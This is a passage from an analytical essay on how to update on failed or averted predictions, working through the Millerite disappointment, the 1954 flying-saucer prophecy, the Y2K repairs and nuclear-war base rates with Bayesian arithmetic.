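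After 22 October, Hiram Edson, who led the believers in Port Gibson, New York, kept the date but reinterpreted what had happened on it. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, quotes his explanation that Christ had not been due to leave the heavenly sanctuary that day, but had entered its inner room for the first time to do some work there before coming to earth. According to Christianity Today's *What Seventh-day Adventists Believe*, the doctrine that followed holds that this work is an "investigative judgment" of believers and that Christ will return when it is complete. Nothing visible on earth, in 1844 or later, would conflict with this doctrine, and the predicted return no longer had a deadline.

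Miller rejected the new reading. "To contend that we were not mistaken, is dishonest," he wrote. He blamed the chronology, noted that other scholars' dates would put the end within "a circle of a few years", and resolved to live in continual expectation. His revised claim still ruled out some outcomes, though only loosely. Each quiet year eliminated one of the disputed dates, like an empty drawer in the desk problem, and once the last had passed he would have had none left. But that works only if no new dates are added. Some of his followers set further dates, including one in 1854, and Melton reports that fewer people accepted a new date after each disappointment.

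### The flood of 21 December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages through her handwriting. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers, and published *When Prophecy Fails* in 1956.

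In the book's account, the group made little effort to win converts before the date and turned most reporters away. On the night of 20 December, Martin repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet saucers that did not come. Early the next morning she produced what became known as the Christmas message, which said the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then telephoned the press themselves, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols outside, hoping the saucers would still come.

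Festinger and his colleagues concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, may respond to a failed prediction by seeking converts. Festinger used the term "cognitive dissonance" for the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with known facts. In his theory, each new convert eases this discomfort by making the belief seem more likely to be true.

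Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compares the book with the researchers' own notes, some of which had only recently become available. He first disputes the book's claim that recruiting began in earnest only after the prophecy failed. The book says that none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received the group's announcement in August printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did so in September. Martin's messages had included instructions to spread the news since April, and her followers were planning a book. Some of Kelly's other examples are weaker because they date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive for one promised pick-up, and the book treats recruiting after that as a response to failure. The evidence from spring and autumn does not have this problem and is enough to undermine the book's claim.

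The notes also show how much the researchers influenced the events they studied. Martin had told Riecken that he was "the favorite son of the Most God". When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his university post for promoting her teachings, followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead told him, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin then began to write the Christmas message. She might have written it anyway, but the episode can't show how such a group behaves when left alone. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the membership.

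Kelly concludes that belief in the prophecy soon collapsed and that the psychologists knowingly misrepresented this. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that, on Kelly's account, the psychologists had themselves made a bold prediction, seen it fail and gone on to win converts to it.

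### What survives of the claim that failure strengthens belief

Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Both stayed in contact with Martin, and all three continued to believe in messages from space. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that their commitment to those beliefs deepened, and that flaws in the study do not undermine cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. Kelly anticipates this objection, arguing that by the book's own standard only belief in Martin's specific prophecy should count, since the book never expected Miller's followers to give up Christianity.

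The disagreement over whether belief survived is partly about which belief is meant. The group soon stopped expecting the flood, but several members still believed that extraterrestrials send messages, and the Laugheads kept some trust in Martin. Charles Laughead's suggestion in 1955 that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted" falls between the two positions. Kelly counts this as backing down. Melton would call it spiritualization, his term for reinterpreting a predicted visible event as an invisible one after it fails to occur, and he regards this as the usual way religious groups survive a failed prophecy. Edson had done the same in 1844. Whether belief survived therefore depends on whether one counts a belief that its holders have made untestable.

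Later studies give little support to the claim that believers try harder to recruit after a prophecy fails. Melton describes a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group, about 135 of whose members spent 42 days in shelters awaiting a nuclear war. They came out declaring victory, but made no greater effort to win converts. After rereading their prophecies, they decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. Kelly cites two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less successfully after failed dates, and one of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm.

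The evidence on whether groups survive is more mixed. A 1999 review by Lorne Dawson, quoted in Aphelis' *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*, found that many survive, for reasons "much more complicated" than the book implies. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome is that the group dies out, and that scholars overlook this because surviving groups are easier to study. Melton cites five groups as survivors, but Kelly says two of them broke up at once and a third shrank severely. Kelly also finds that groups do better when their prophecies come from a widely accepted source such as the Bible, which would help explain why Miller's movement left churches behind and Martin's did not.

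Miller's followers provide some evidence for the original claim. Christianity Today reports that after the first window closed, excitement revived around the October date and seemed greater than ever. But the revival depended on a new date, and when that one failed, most of the followers were completely disillusioned.

A group can also look more fervent while each of its members becomes less so. *When Prophecy Fails* counted 33 people at the meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, where the Laugheads lived. Eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts and 18 were hardly members. Suppose the committed gave the prophecy a 90% chance, the doubters 50% and the rest 20%, for an average of 43%. If its failure cut the confidence of the committed to 60% and drove everyone else away, the average among those who stayed would rise to 60%. There is good evidence that some committed people keep part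 of a belief after it fails, but not that the failure strengthens their belief.

### Which assumption failed

Miller's first two claims were falsifiable in Popper's sense. Popper wanted theorists to say in advance what would make them give up a theory, and to accept the result. But a prediction almost never follows from one theory alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a failed prediction refutes a theory only together with its auxiliary assumptions, "as a corporate body" in Quine's words (quoted in Gershman, 2019).

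Miller's date depended on several assumptions:

- The Bible reveals when Christ will return.
- A prophetic day means a year.
- The 2,300 days began in 457 BC.
- The cleansing of the sanctuary at the end of those days means Christ's return to earth.

The predicted event did not occur in 1844, so at least one of these assumptions was false. Miller blamed the starting date, Edson blamed the meaning given to the cleansing, and a sceptic would have blamed the first assumption.

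Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) shows how probability theory constrains the way people divide blame among their assumptions when a prediction fails. Suppose a believer is 99% sure that the Bible reveals the date of Christ's return and 60% sure of the chronology used to calculate it, and expects Christ to come on that day if and only if both are right. When he does not come, the believer's confidence in the first assumption should fall only to 97.5%, while confidence in the second should fall to 1.5%. A sceptic who starts with 10% for the first and the same 60% for the second should end with about 4% and 57%. Both have updated correctly, and they blame different assumptions because their priors differ. We may therefore not need cognitive dissonance to explain why a believer keeps the faith after one failed date.

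This also shows a limit of the method, because the result depends heavily on the priors. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard probabilistic solution begs the question against those who say the problem has no solution, and he proposes a different one. A defender of Popper can answer Duhem more directly by also testing the auxiliary assumptions, as *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) recommends.

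In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and the fault turned out to lie in Newton's theory. Both assumptions were legitimate, because each gave astronomers a place to look. Popper accepted added assumptions that make a theory easier to test, as these did, and objected to those that make it harder to test.

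### The price of a rescue

Suppose a theory gives a disaster a 95% chance of happening by a certain date, and a rival view gives it 1%. The date passes quietly. A defender now says that some hidden factor delayed the disaster. Before the deadline, even people who accepted the theory would have given this factor only a 2% chance of existing, though if it does exist, a quiet period was certain. The survival probability under the theory is then

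S = 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.069

Without the added assumption, the probability of a miss under the theory was 0.05. With it, the miss favors the rival by about 14 to 1 instead of about 20 to 1. An observer who began with equal credence in both views should give the theory 6.5% instead of 4.8%. For that observer, the defender's full story, that the theory is right and the hidden factor caused the delay, has a probability of 1.9%. Even someone certain of the theory should give the hidden factor only a 29% chance, because an ordinary miss, with no hidden factor, is still the more likely explanation.

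The rescue fails because an assumption with a 2% probability can add at most two percentage points to the probability of survival. A defender may answer that the assumption was always more likely than 2%, but then the forecast should have given the catastrophe a lower probability from the start.

| Prior of the added assumption | Forecast the theory really supported | Odds lost to the 1% rival | Credence in the theory afterwards |
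|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 19.8 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 2% | 93% | 14.3 to 1 | 6.5% |
| 20% | 76% | 4.1 to 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 to 1 | 35% |

With a prior of 50%, the theory remains fairly plausible after the quiet period, but its defender has to admit that the theory never justified a forecast of 95%.

Rescues look much more attractive to people who were nearly certain. If the theory had given the disaster a 99.9% chance, bad luck would explain the miss very poorly, so a believer in the theory should give the same hidden factor a 95% chance. That may be why followers of a confident prophet find even strange explanations convincing. For an outsider, the miss still counts against the theory by about 47 to 1.

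### Telling an honest revision from a rescue

The same arithmetic gives a test for a moved deadline, in the form of three questions.

1. Does the new date follow from new evidence, apart from the fact that the old one passed? Such evidence can raise a low prior. The missed date can't do this by itself, because the calculation has already counted it.
2. Did the forecaster state the possibility beforehand? If so, and if the forecast allowed for it, the forecaster has already paid for it with a lower probability.
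3. Does the revised claim still forbid anything? If it gives every quiet period a probability of 1, it can't lose to a rival, but it also can't gain on a rival that expected quiet too.

| Revision | New evidence | Stated beforehand | What it still forbade |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1843 to 1844 | An error in arithmetic | Only as Miller's general "if" | Quiet beyond 1844 |
| 22 October 1844 | None | The month, in a letter by Miller | An ordinary 23 October |
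| Miller's "continual expectation" | None | Only as the same "if" | Quiet well beyond the disputed dates |
| Edson's event in heaven | None | No | Nothing observable |
| Martin's Christmas message | None | No | The flood |

The correction for the missing year zero was honest, since anyone could check it and it could move the date by only one year. The October date had weaker support. About eighteen months earlier, before his first window closed, Miller had named the seventh month as a probable time, but the argument for the exact day rested on old texts. The October prediction was still honest in one important respect, because its supporters accepted a test they could fail within months. The Coalinga explanation for the late Parkfield earthquake does well on the first two questions, though it covers only part of the delay.

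Martin's message ruled out only the flood she had predicted. Nobody outside the group expected a flood either, so each dry day was as probable on the ordinary view as on hers. She claimed that the people who heard the warning had averted the disaster, much as some of Ehrlich's defenders say that his warnings prevented the famines. A critic can check their claim against records of family planning and food production, but nobody could measure how much light her group had spread.

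Kelly reports that within two years Martin was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. The failure had counted most heavily against her claim that her messages could date a disaster. She had given up that claim and was left with another open-ended prediction.

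## The year 2000 computer problem

Dorothy Martin's group claimed to have averted the flood, which nobody could check. After 1 January 2000, people who had spent years repairing computers also claimed to have prevented a disaster. They had a far better case, because outsiders could inspect both the fault and the repairs. But nobody could tell from the quiet New Year alone whether the repairs had removed a serious danger or the danger had always been small.

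### The fault and the repairs

Early programmers stored only the last two digits of a year to save expensive memory, so a computer that reached 2000 might read "00" as 1900. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), a review of the British repair programme, reports that in 1996 a computer rejected a batch of tinned corned beef with a use-by year of 00 because it calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date.

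Predictions for 1 January 2000 varied widely. Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Others expected civilisation to collapse. Many of the worst fears concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and chemical plants, which might all fail at once. By November 1999 officials were much calmer. The Office of International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999) reports that John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, expected electricity, telephones and banking to keep working, though "not every system will be fixed".

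*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives official cost estimates of $8.34 billion for the federal government and about $100 billion for the whole United States. World totals were little better than guesses. Koskinen estimated $200 billion by assuming that the United States accounted for about half, while a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion. In Britain, central government spent about £380 million, the health service in England £350 million, and local government in England and Wales an estimated £200 million. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, the federal auditor, records that 21% of the main US agencies' most important systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999.

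Hundreds of things did go wrong. A US military satellite system could not process its data normally until 3 January. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight US sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in severe weather. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and the Hong Kong police had to repair their breathalysers. Bennett's committee, which could not verify every item on its long list of reported problems, found no serious disruption anywhere.

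### When a warning prevents the disaster

A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that leads people to prevent what it predicts. Umpleby noted that dire forecasts could motivate people to repair their equipment, while reassuring ones could make them complacent. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) tells a parable about a German town before the year 1000. The town hears a rumour that the new age will bring rats and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the city fathers demand to know why they spent so much.

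Let d be the probability that a hypothesis gives to a disaster if nobody acts. Let e be the effectiveness of the action, meaning the share of that probability that it removes. The survival probability is then

S = 1 − d(1 − e)

and the Bayes factor for a quiet deadline is

S1 / S0 = (1 − d1(1 − e)) / (1 − d0(1 − e))

Without effective action, e is zero and the factor is (1 − d1)/(1 − d0). In the table, the chance of disaster if nobody acts is 90% under the hypothesis that the threat is serious and 1% under its rival. The observer starts with equal credence in both.

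| Effectiveness of the action | Chance of quiet if the threat is serious | Chance of quiet if it is minor | Odds lost by "serious" | Credence in "serious" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9.9 to 1 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.995 | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |
| 99% | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 1.01 to 1 | 49.8% |

As the action becomes more effective, the Bayes factor approaches 1 and a quiet deadline provides less evidence against the threat. The factor never exceeds 1, so a quiet deadline cannot be evidence for the threat either. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), an interview given that January, Koskinen treated the smooth date change as a sign that the repairs had worked. That inference is sound only for someone who already believes in the threat, and a sceptic learns almost nothing about the repairs. Someone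 who was certain of the threat and had thought the repairs equally likely to be 99% effective or useless should afterwards be 91% sure that they had worked.

Some forecasters don't get this protection, because they predicted disaster despite the repairs. Koskinen recalled that many of the doomsayers were programmers who thought nobody could finish the repairs in time, since large software projects usually run late. Their forecasts resemble Ehrlich's prediction of famine despite any crash programme, so the first row of the table applies to them.

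### Testing the threat directly

Inspections of systems before they were repaired provide evidence that does not depend on what happened at midnight. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that 35% of the systems it checked needed fixing and 18% needed major work. Both organisations had to justify their spending, and a system that needed fixing would not necessarily have caused much harm. The figures are still fairly good evidence that large administrative systems were at risk.

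Tests of embedded chips, by contrast, found a much lower failure rate than predicted. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had projected that 2 to 3% of the chips would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. Koskinen thought there were 30 to 50 billion chips in the world, so the expected number of failures fell from at least 600 million to at most 500,000. Anyone whose forecast of collapse depended on the chips should have largely abandoned it before the deadline.

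### The people who did not prepare

The other way is to look for places where e was low, which should have suffered if the threat was serious. Officials had named several such groups beforehand, so sceptics did not pick them after seeing the results. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) warned in February that over 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized firms had not started work, and that the biggest impact might be abroad. In November President Clinton expected no major national breakdowns but was still worried about small businesses, schools, hospitals and developing countries, according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. Nextgov's *Half of nation's 911 centers are Y2K-ready* (1999) reports how ready the emergency call centres were on 1 October, with three months left. A Small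 Business Administration report, cited in Cannabis Business Times' *Small Businesses Ignoring Y2K*, counted 1.5 million small firms that planned to wait and fix whatever broke.

The economist John Quiggin argued in the Australian press in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, made the fullest case from these comparisons. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Yet Italy fared much as Australia did, and small firms and schools that had done little to prepare reopened with few problems. Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted, and that it would have been enough to repair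 most systems only if they failed ("fix on failure"). He made an exception for the few critical systems that have to run continuously.

Quiggin also thought that evidence from 1999 should have settled the matter. Many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and he knew of no critical system that had failed. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since he knew of no critical failures in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This was too confident, because under Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, a clean record over the first 35% of the exposure gives only a 35% chance that the other 65% will be clean too. But one or two critical failures would have fallen far short of collapse, so the lack of known critical failures in 1999 was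 still strong interim evidence against a forecast of collapse.

Quiggin's claim that European countries were "evidently unaffected" is too strong. The Senate committee listed problems in Italy that included failed systems in the Naples and Venice courthouses, a court in Bari whose computer erased its 1999 data, and problems in 20 small town governments. It also reported malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. In the United States, officials traced most of the misdated Medicare claims to providers that had not upgraded. Shops that skipped a free software update charged some customers' cards twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had done the same could not open its accounts.

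The fault was real, and people who ignored it were more likely to have trouble. But most of them could fix the problem in hours or days. A policy of fixing systems only after they fail depends on repairs being that quick.

### Why the unprepared might have been safe anyway

Defenders of the repair work reply that these groups were better protected than they looked. In the table's terms, they claim that e was higher than it seemed, or that d was lower.

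The first reply is that countries that started late could use the work of those that started early. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations set up to coordinate the effort, reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but eventually only a few pennies, because automatic tools had improved. Software makers gave away fixes, multinational companies repaired their foreign plants, and Britain briefed over 40 countries. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts and found no problem, so late starters did not have to test theirs.

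Quiggin answers that borrowing could hardly have worked if the danger had required people to check vast numbers of individual devices. He is right about the chips. The early starters' news about lifts was mainly that there was nothing to fix, which supports the sceptics' view of the threat. His other answer, that Australia could have copied Italy and waited, is weaker, because somebody had to do the first tests and write the tools. A large bank could not have waited either. The US government began coordinated work in 1995 and was still repairing systems in mid-1999.

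A second reply is that unprepared countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in most developing countries still used analogue controls, which did not depend on the date. This is a good explanation for very poor countries. Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. The Cooperation Center's figures also count against this explanation. Its index of spending, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the Center saw no significant difference in outcomes. Sweden's systems may have been more complex, but complexity would have to account for a very large gap in spending.

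Defenders also say that much of the protection was cheap or late. Some organisations turned their clocks back, shut equipment down over midnight, worked by hand or kept extra staff on call. These measures probably helped, but they are close to what Quiggin recommended, so they do little to justify the expensive programmes.

The last reply is that some failures went unreported. According to Deseret News, Bennett told the Senate that people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about theirs. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported some there. Embarrassment could explain silence about a broken payroll program, but a national power cut would have been noticed even if nobody reported it to the Center.

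Suppose that, if the threat was serious, lower dependence on computers cut the chance of disaster in Italy from 90% to 50%, and borrowed repairs halved it again to 25%. Italy would then have had a 75% chance of avoiding disaster even if the threat was serious, so the absence of disaster there would count against a serious threat by only 1.3 to 1. Five such groups would bring the total to about 4 to 1 if they were independent, but they shared software and suppliers. They were not a random sample either, because the organisations that started early tended to be those with the most to lose.

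### What the reviews concluded

The official reviews all judged the work a success. The Senate committee called the spending justified, though it found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". This means the committee had considered a quiet result abroad fairly unlikely. Its explanations included borrowed repairs and last-minute work. These are added assumptions, like those of 1844, but other people can check them.

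At a House hearing that January, Representative Stephen Horn argued that company boards would never have allowed hundreds of millions of dollars to be spent on unnecessary work. Computerworld observed that the panel did not know whether some of the money had been wasted. Horn's argument is weak because, as Quiggin points out, managers risked blame and lawsuits if they did too little but almost nothing if they did too much. Koskinen similarly remarked that no manager could excuse a major failure by pointing to the money saved. In *Y2K*, which looks back after 25 years, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

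The evidence is strong enough to reject the forecast that ordinary equipment would fail everywhere at once, and it suggests that many small organisations could have waited. We can conclude much less from it about large banks and government payment systems, because nearly all of them made repairs, which leaves no unprepared group to compare them with. The argument that they would otherwise have failed depends on what programmers found in the code. That argument is fairly good, and Quiggin partly accepts it by making an exception for critical systems.

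### What to state before the deadline

A forecaster who wants to credit prevention afterwards has to say beforehand which action would prevent the disaster, how much of it would be enough, and what should happen where people do not take it. The year 2000 forecasters did well on the first, since everyone knew the action was to find and correct the faulty dates. They did badly on the second, because agencies counted the systems they had repaired but few people said what level of repair would make a country safe. Afterwards, almost any amount of work could pass for enough. The forecasters were commendably open about the third, and made real predictions of trouble in Italy, small firms and schools, though these mostly failed.

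Stating how much repairs would lower the risk, along with the chance that they will be completed, also fixes the overall forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 90% chance if nobody acts and 5% if people complete the repairs, and thinks it 80% likely that they will. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%. A forecaster who announced 90% without saying that it assumed no repairs cannot claim to have meant 22% after the disaster fails to occur.

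A forecaster could usefully predict what will happen where no one acts, for example that 30% of firms that install no updates will be unable to bill customers or pay staff for a week. If a rival predicts 3%, finding no trouble at ten such firms would favour the rival's forecast by 26 to 1, provided the firms used different software. Finding no trouble at firms that had installed the updates would be almost no evidence either way, however many there were. If everyone is going to make repairs, the forecaster can name a different test, such as setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of the system and recording what stops working.

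## Nuclear war since 1945

Before 2000, engineers could set the clock forward on a spare computer and see what stopped working, but forecasters cannot run a similar test for nuclear war and have only the historical record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, a span of 81 years by late 2026. Dividing events by years gives a rate of zero, which would mean that nuclear war cannot happen. Anyone who thinks it can happen needs another way to estimate a rate from a record with no events.

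### From a certainty to a yearly chance

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned that unless governments changed course, several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. He called this a "certainty". Taken literally, that means there was no chance of ten years passing without it happening, so by 1971 the forecast was false. If "certainty" is read as 95%, what happened was about 18 times as likely under a rival forecast that put the risk at 1% a year as under Snow's.

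Snow's condition gives him a partial defence. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground, and in 1968 countries began signing a treaty against the weapons' spread. But the world's stock of warheads kept growing, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964, so much of the danger he described was still there in 1970. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had attached a broader condition to a forecast in 1951. He wrote that by the end of the century the world would see human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". None of these happened, but a defender could use that clause to excuse almost any outcome.

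Later analysts mostly estimate the chance of nuclear war per year. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* collects such estimates, including 0.0001% to 7% from Barrett and colleagues (2013), 1.4% from Lundgren (2013), and 0.02% to 0.5% from the cryptographer Martin Hellman in 2008. By 2021, in *An existential discussion*, written with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, Hellman favoured about 1%. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he explains that he had earlier chosen cautious numbers to avoid seeming alarmist, and had since stopped doing so. The higher figure therefore partly reflects a change of method. The 13 years without nuclear war between the two estimates should, on their own, have lowered it slightly.

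Forecasters with good track records tend to give lower figures. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of the site's professional forecasters gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, the year Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* describes a survey in which 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people who have done unusually well at predicting world events) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least ten million people by 2045. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives median estimates of 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

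| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, upper end | Nuclear war | 7% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war | 1.4% |
| Hellman, later estimate | Major nuclear war | about 1% |
| Metaculus professionals, for 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |
| Surveyed experts, to 2045 | Ten million deaths | about 0.26% |
| Surveyed superforecasters, to 2045 | Ten million deaths | about 0.05% |

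The last two rows spread the survey answers evenly over about 20 years. Some of the disagreement in the table comes only from different definitions, since a single bomb on a battlefield would not kill ten million people. In January 2024 the wider crowd on Metaculus gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war before 2050, or about 1.3% a year.

### What the record rules out

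If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81. The table compares four values of p for an observer who considered them equally likely in 1945.

| Chance of war per year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Odds lost to the 0.1% rate | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | – | 59% |
| 1% | 44% | 2.1 to 1 | 28% |
| 2% | 19% | 4.7 to 1 | 12% |
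| 5% | 1.6% | 59 to 1 | 1% |

The years without nuclear war count heavily against an annual risk of 5% but very little against one of 1%. At 1% a year, a war by now was only slightly more likely than not. The observer's average estimate falls from 2% a year to about 0.6%, mostly because the highest rate now gets almost no weight.

One upper limit on the annual risk is the probability, p, that would have made 81 years without a nuclear war only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^81 equal to 0.05 gives 3.6%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at about 3/n after n trials without an event, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 81 years, that gives 3.7%. The 7% at the top of Barrett and colleagues' range is well above this limit, and *Time to nuclear Armageddon* rejects it as a constant rate because it would have made a war within 70 years 99% likely. Hellman uses a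 looser upper bound of 10%, at which the 66 quiet years he counts would have had about a one in a thousand chance.

He counts 66 years because he dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. Counting from that year makes the record 71 years long in 2026 and raises the limit to 4.2%, a smaller difference than one might expect.

The rule of three gives an upper limit but no best estimate, so many people use Laplace's rule of succession, applied earlier to the possible arrest of Juan Guaidó. With no nuclear wars in 81 yearly trials, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/83, or 1.2%. Sevilla and Erdil's version, which does not depend on how time is divided into trials, gives almost the same figure for one year and 19% for the period to 2045.

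That 19% is nearly four times the experts' median and 19 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap arises because the survey asked about a narrower event. The rest arises because Laplace's rule uses only the count of quiet years and leaves out all other evidence, including leaders' very strong reasons not to start a nuclear war. An observer who applied the rule from 1945 would have begun with a 50% chance of war in the first year, and would have given 81 quiet years a chance of only 1 in 82. A forecaster who said 1% every year would have given those quiet years a probability about 36 times as high. The rule gives sensible estimates after a long record only because they fall so quickly from an absurdly high start.

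### How fast an estimate should fall

An observer who already knows something about the risk can use a gamma prior, which spreads credence over possible yearly rates λ in proportion to

λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

The average of this distribution is a/b. If the true rate is λ, the chance of t quiet years is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is the same kind of curve with b + t in place of b, so after t quiet years the average estimate falls from a/b to a/(b + t). The observer's prior has the same weight as having watched for b years and seen a events, and the quiet period adds t years to b without changing a.

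Four observers could all have said 2% a year in 1945 and still disagree by a factor of four today.

| Years the prior is worth (b) | Events (a) | Estimate in 1945 | Estimate after 81 quiet years | Chance given in 1945 to 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.47% | 49% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.76% | 38% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 1.7% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 2.0% | 20% |

The estimate halves after exactly b quiet years. Someone with a b of 25 had to halve it by 1970, while someone with a b of 5,000 has hardly had to change it. Two people who react very differently to the same quiet period may therefore both be following the rule, and their disagreement should be about b.

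A large b needs evidence behind it. An engineer who has run a pump for thousands of hours has that evidence, but a person in 1945 judging the danger of a weapon a few weeks old did not, and a b of a few decades would have been generous. A record of ten great-power wars in five centuries probably supports a b well below 500, because none of those powers had nuclear weapons and it is hard to say how much a war between Austria and Prussia should count.

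Under the same formula, the next few years can change the estimate very little. If b is 50, one more year without nuclear war lowers it by less than 1%.

### Near misses

Looking only at whether a war happened ignores a lot of information about how close one came. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means no war. A coin that lands flat on tails every time is probably weighted that way, but one that teeters on its edge before falling is less reassuring. He uses the supersonic airliner Concorde to show how to learn from near misses. Concorde had no fatal accidents before July 2000, when a tire burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. An analyst could have seen the danger before any crash, because Concorde's tires had already been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tire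 failures had pierced a tank.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the clearest nuclear example. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of about 0.5% to 0.8%, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. The peaceful ending does not settle which estimate was right, because it was only 1.5 to 2 times as likely under Bundy's estimate as under Kennedy's.

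Evidence that historians found later helps more. Neither man knew at the time that the Soviet submarines that American destroyers were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. Decades later, a crew member said that one captain had ordered his torpedo armed before another officer persuaded him to back down. The two men also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured. Both facts are reasons to think that Bundy's figure was too low.

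In a 2021 podcast conversation quoted in the forum discussion *nuclear war anthropics*, the host Julia Galef said that she would have given many of the nuclear near misses about a 25% chance of leading to war. But together those estimates made the absence of war so surprising that she doubted her ability to judge any of the incidents. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that large totals suggest the method is going wrong. If ten independent incidents each carried a 25% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 5.6%. At 2% each it was 82%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by about 15 to 1. On this argument, a long list of near misses without a war shows that each was less likely to lead to war than it seemed.

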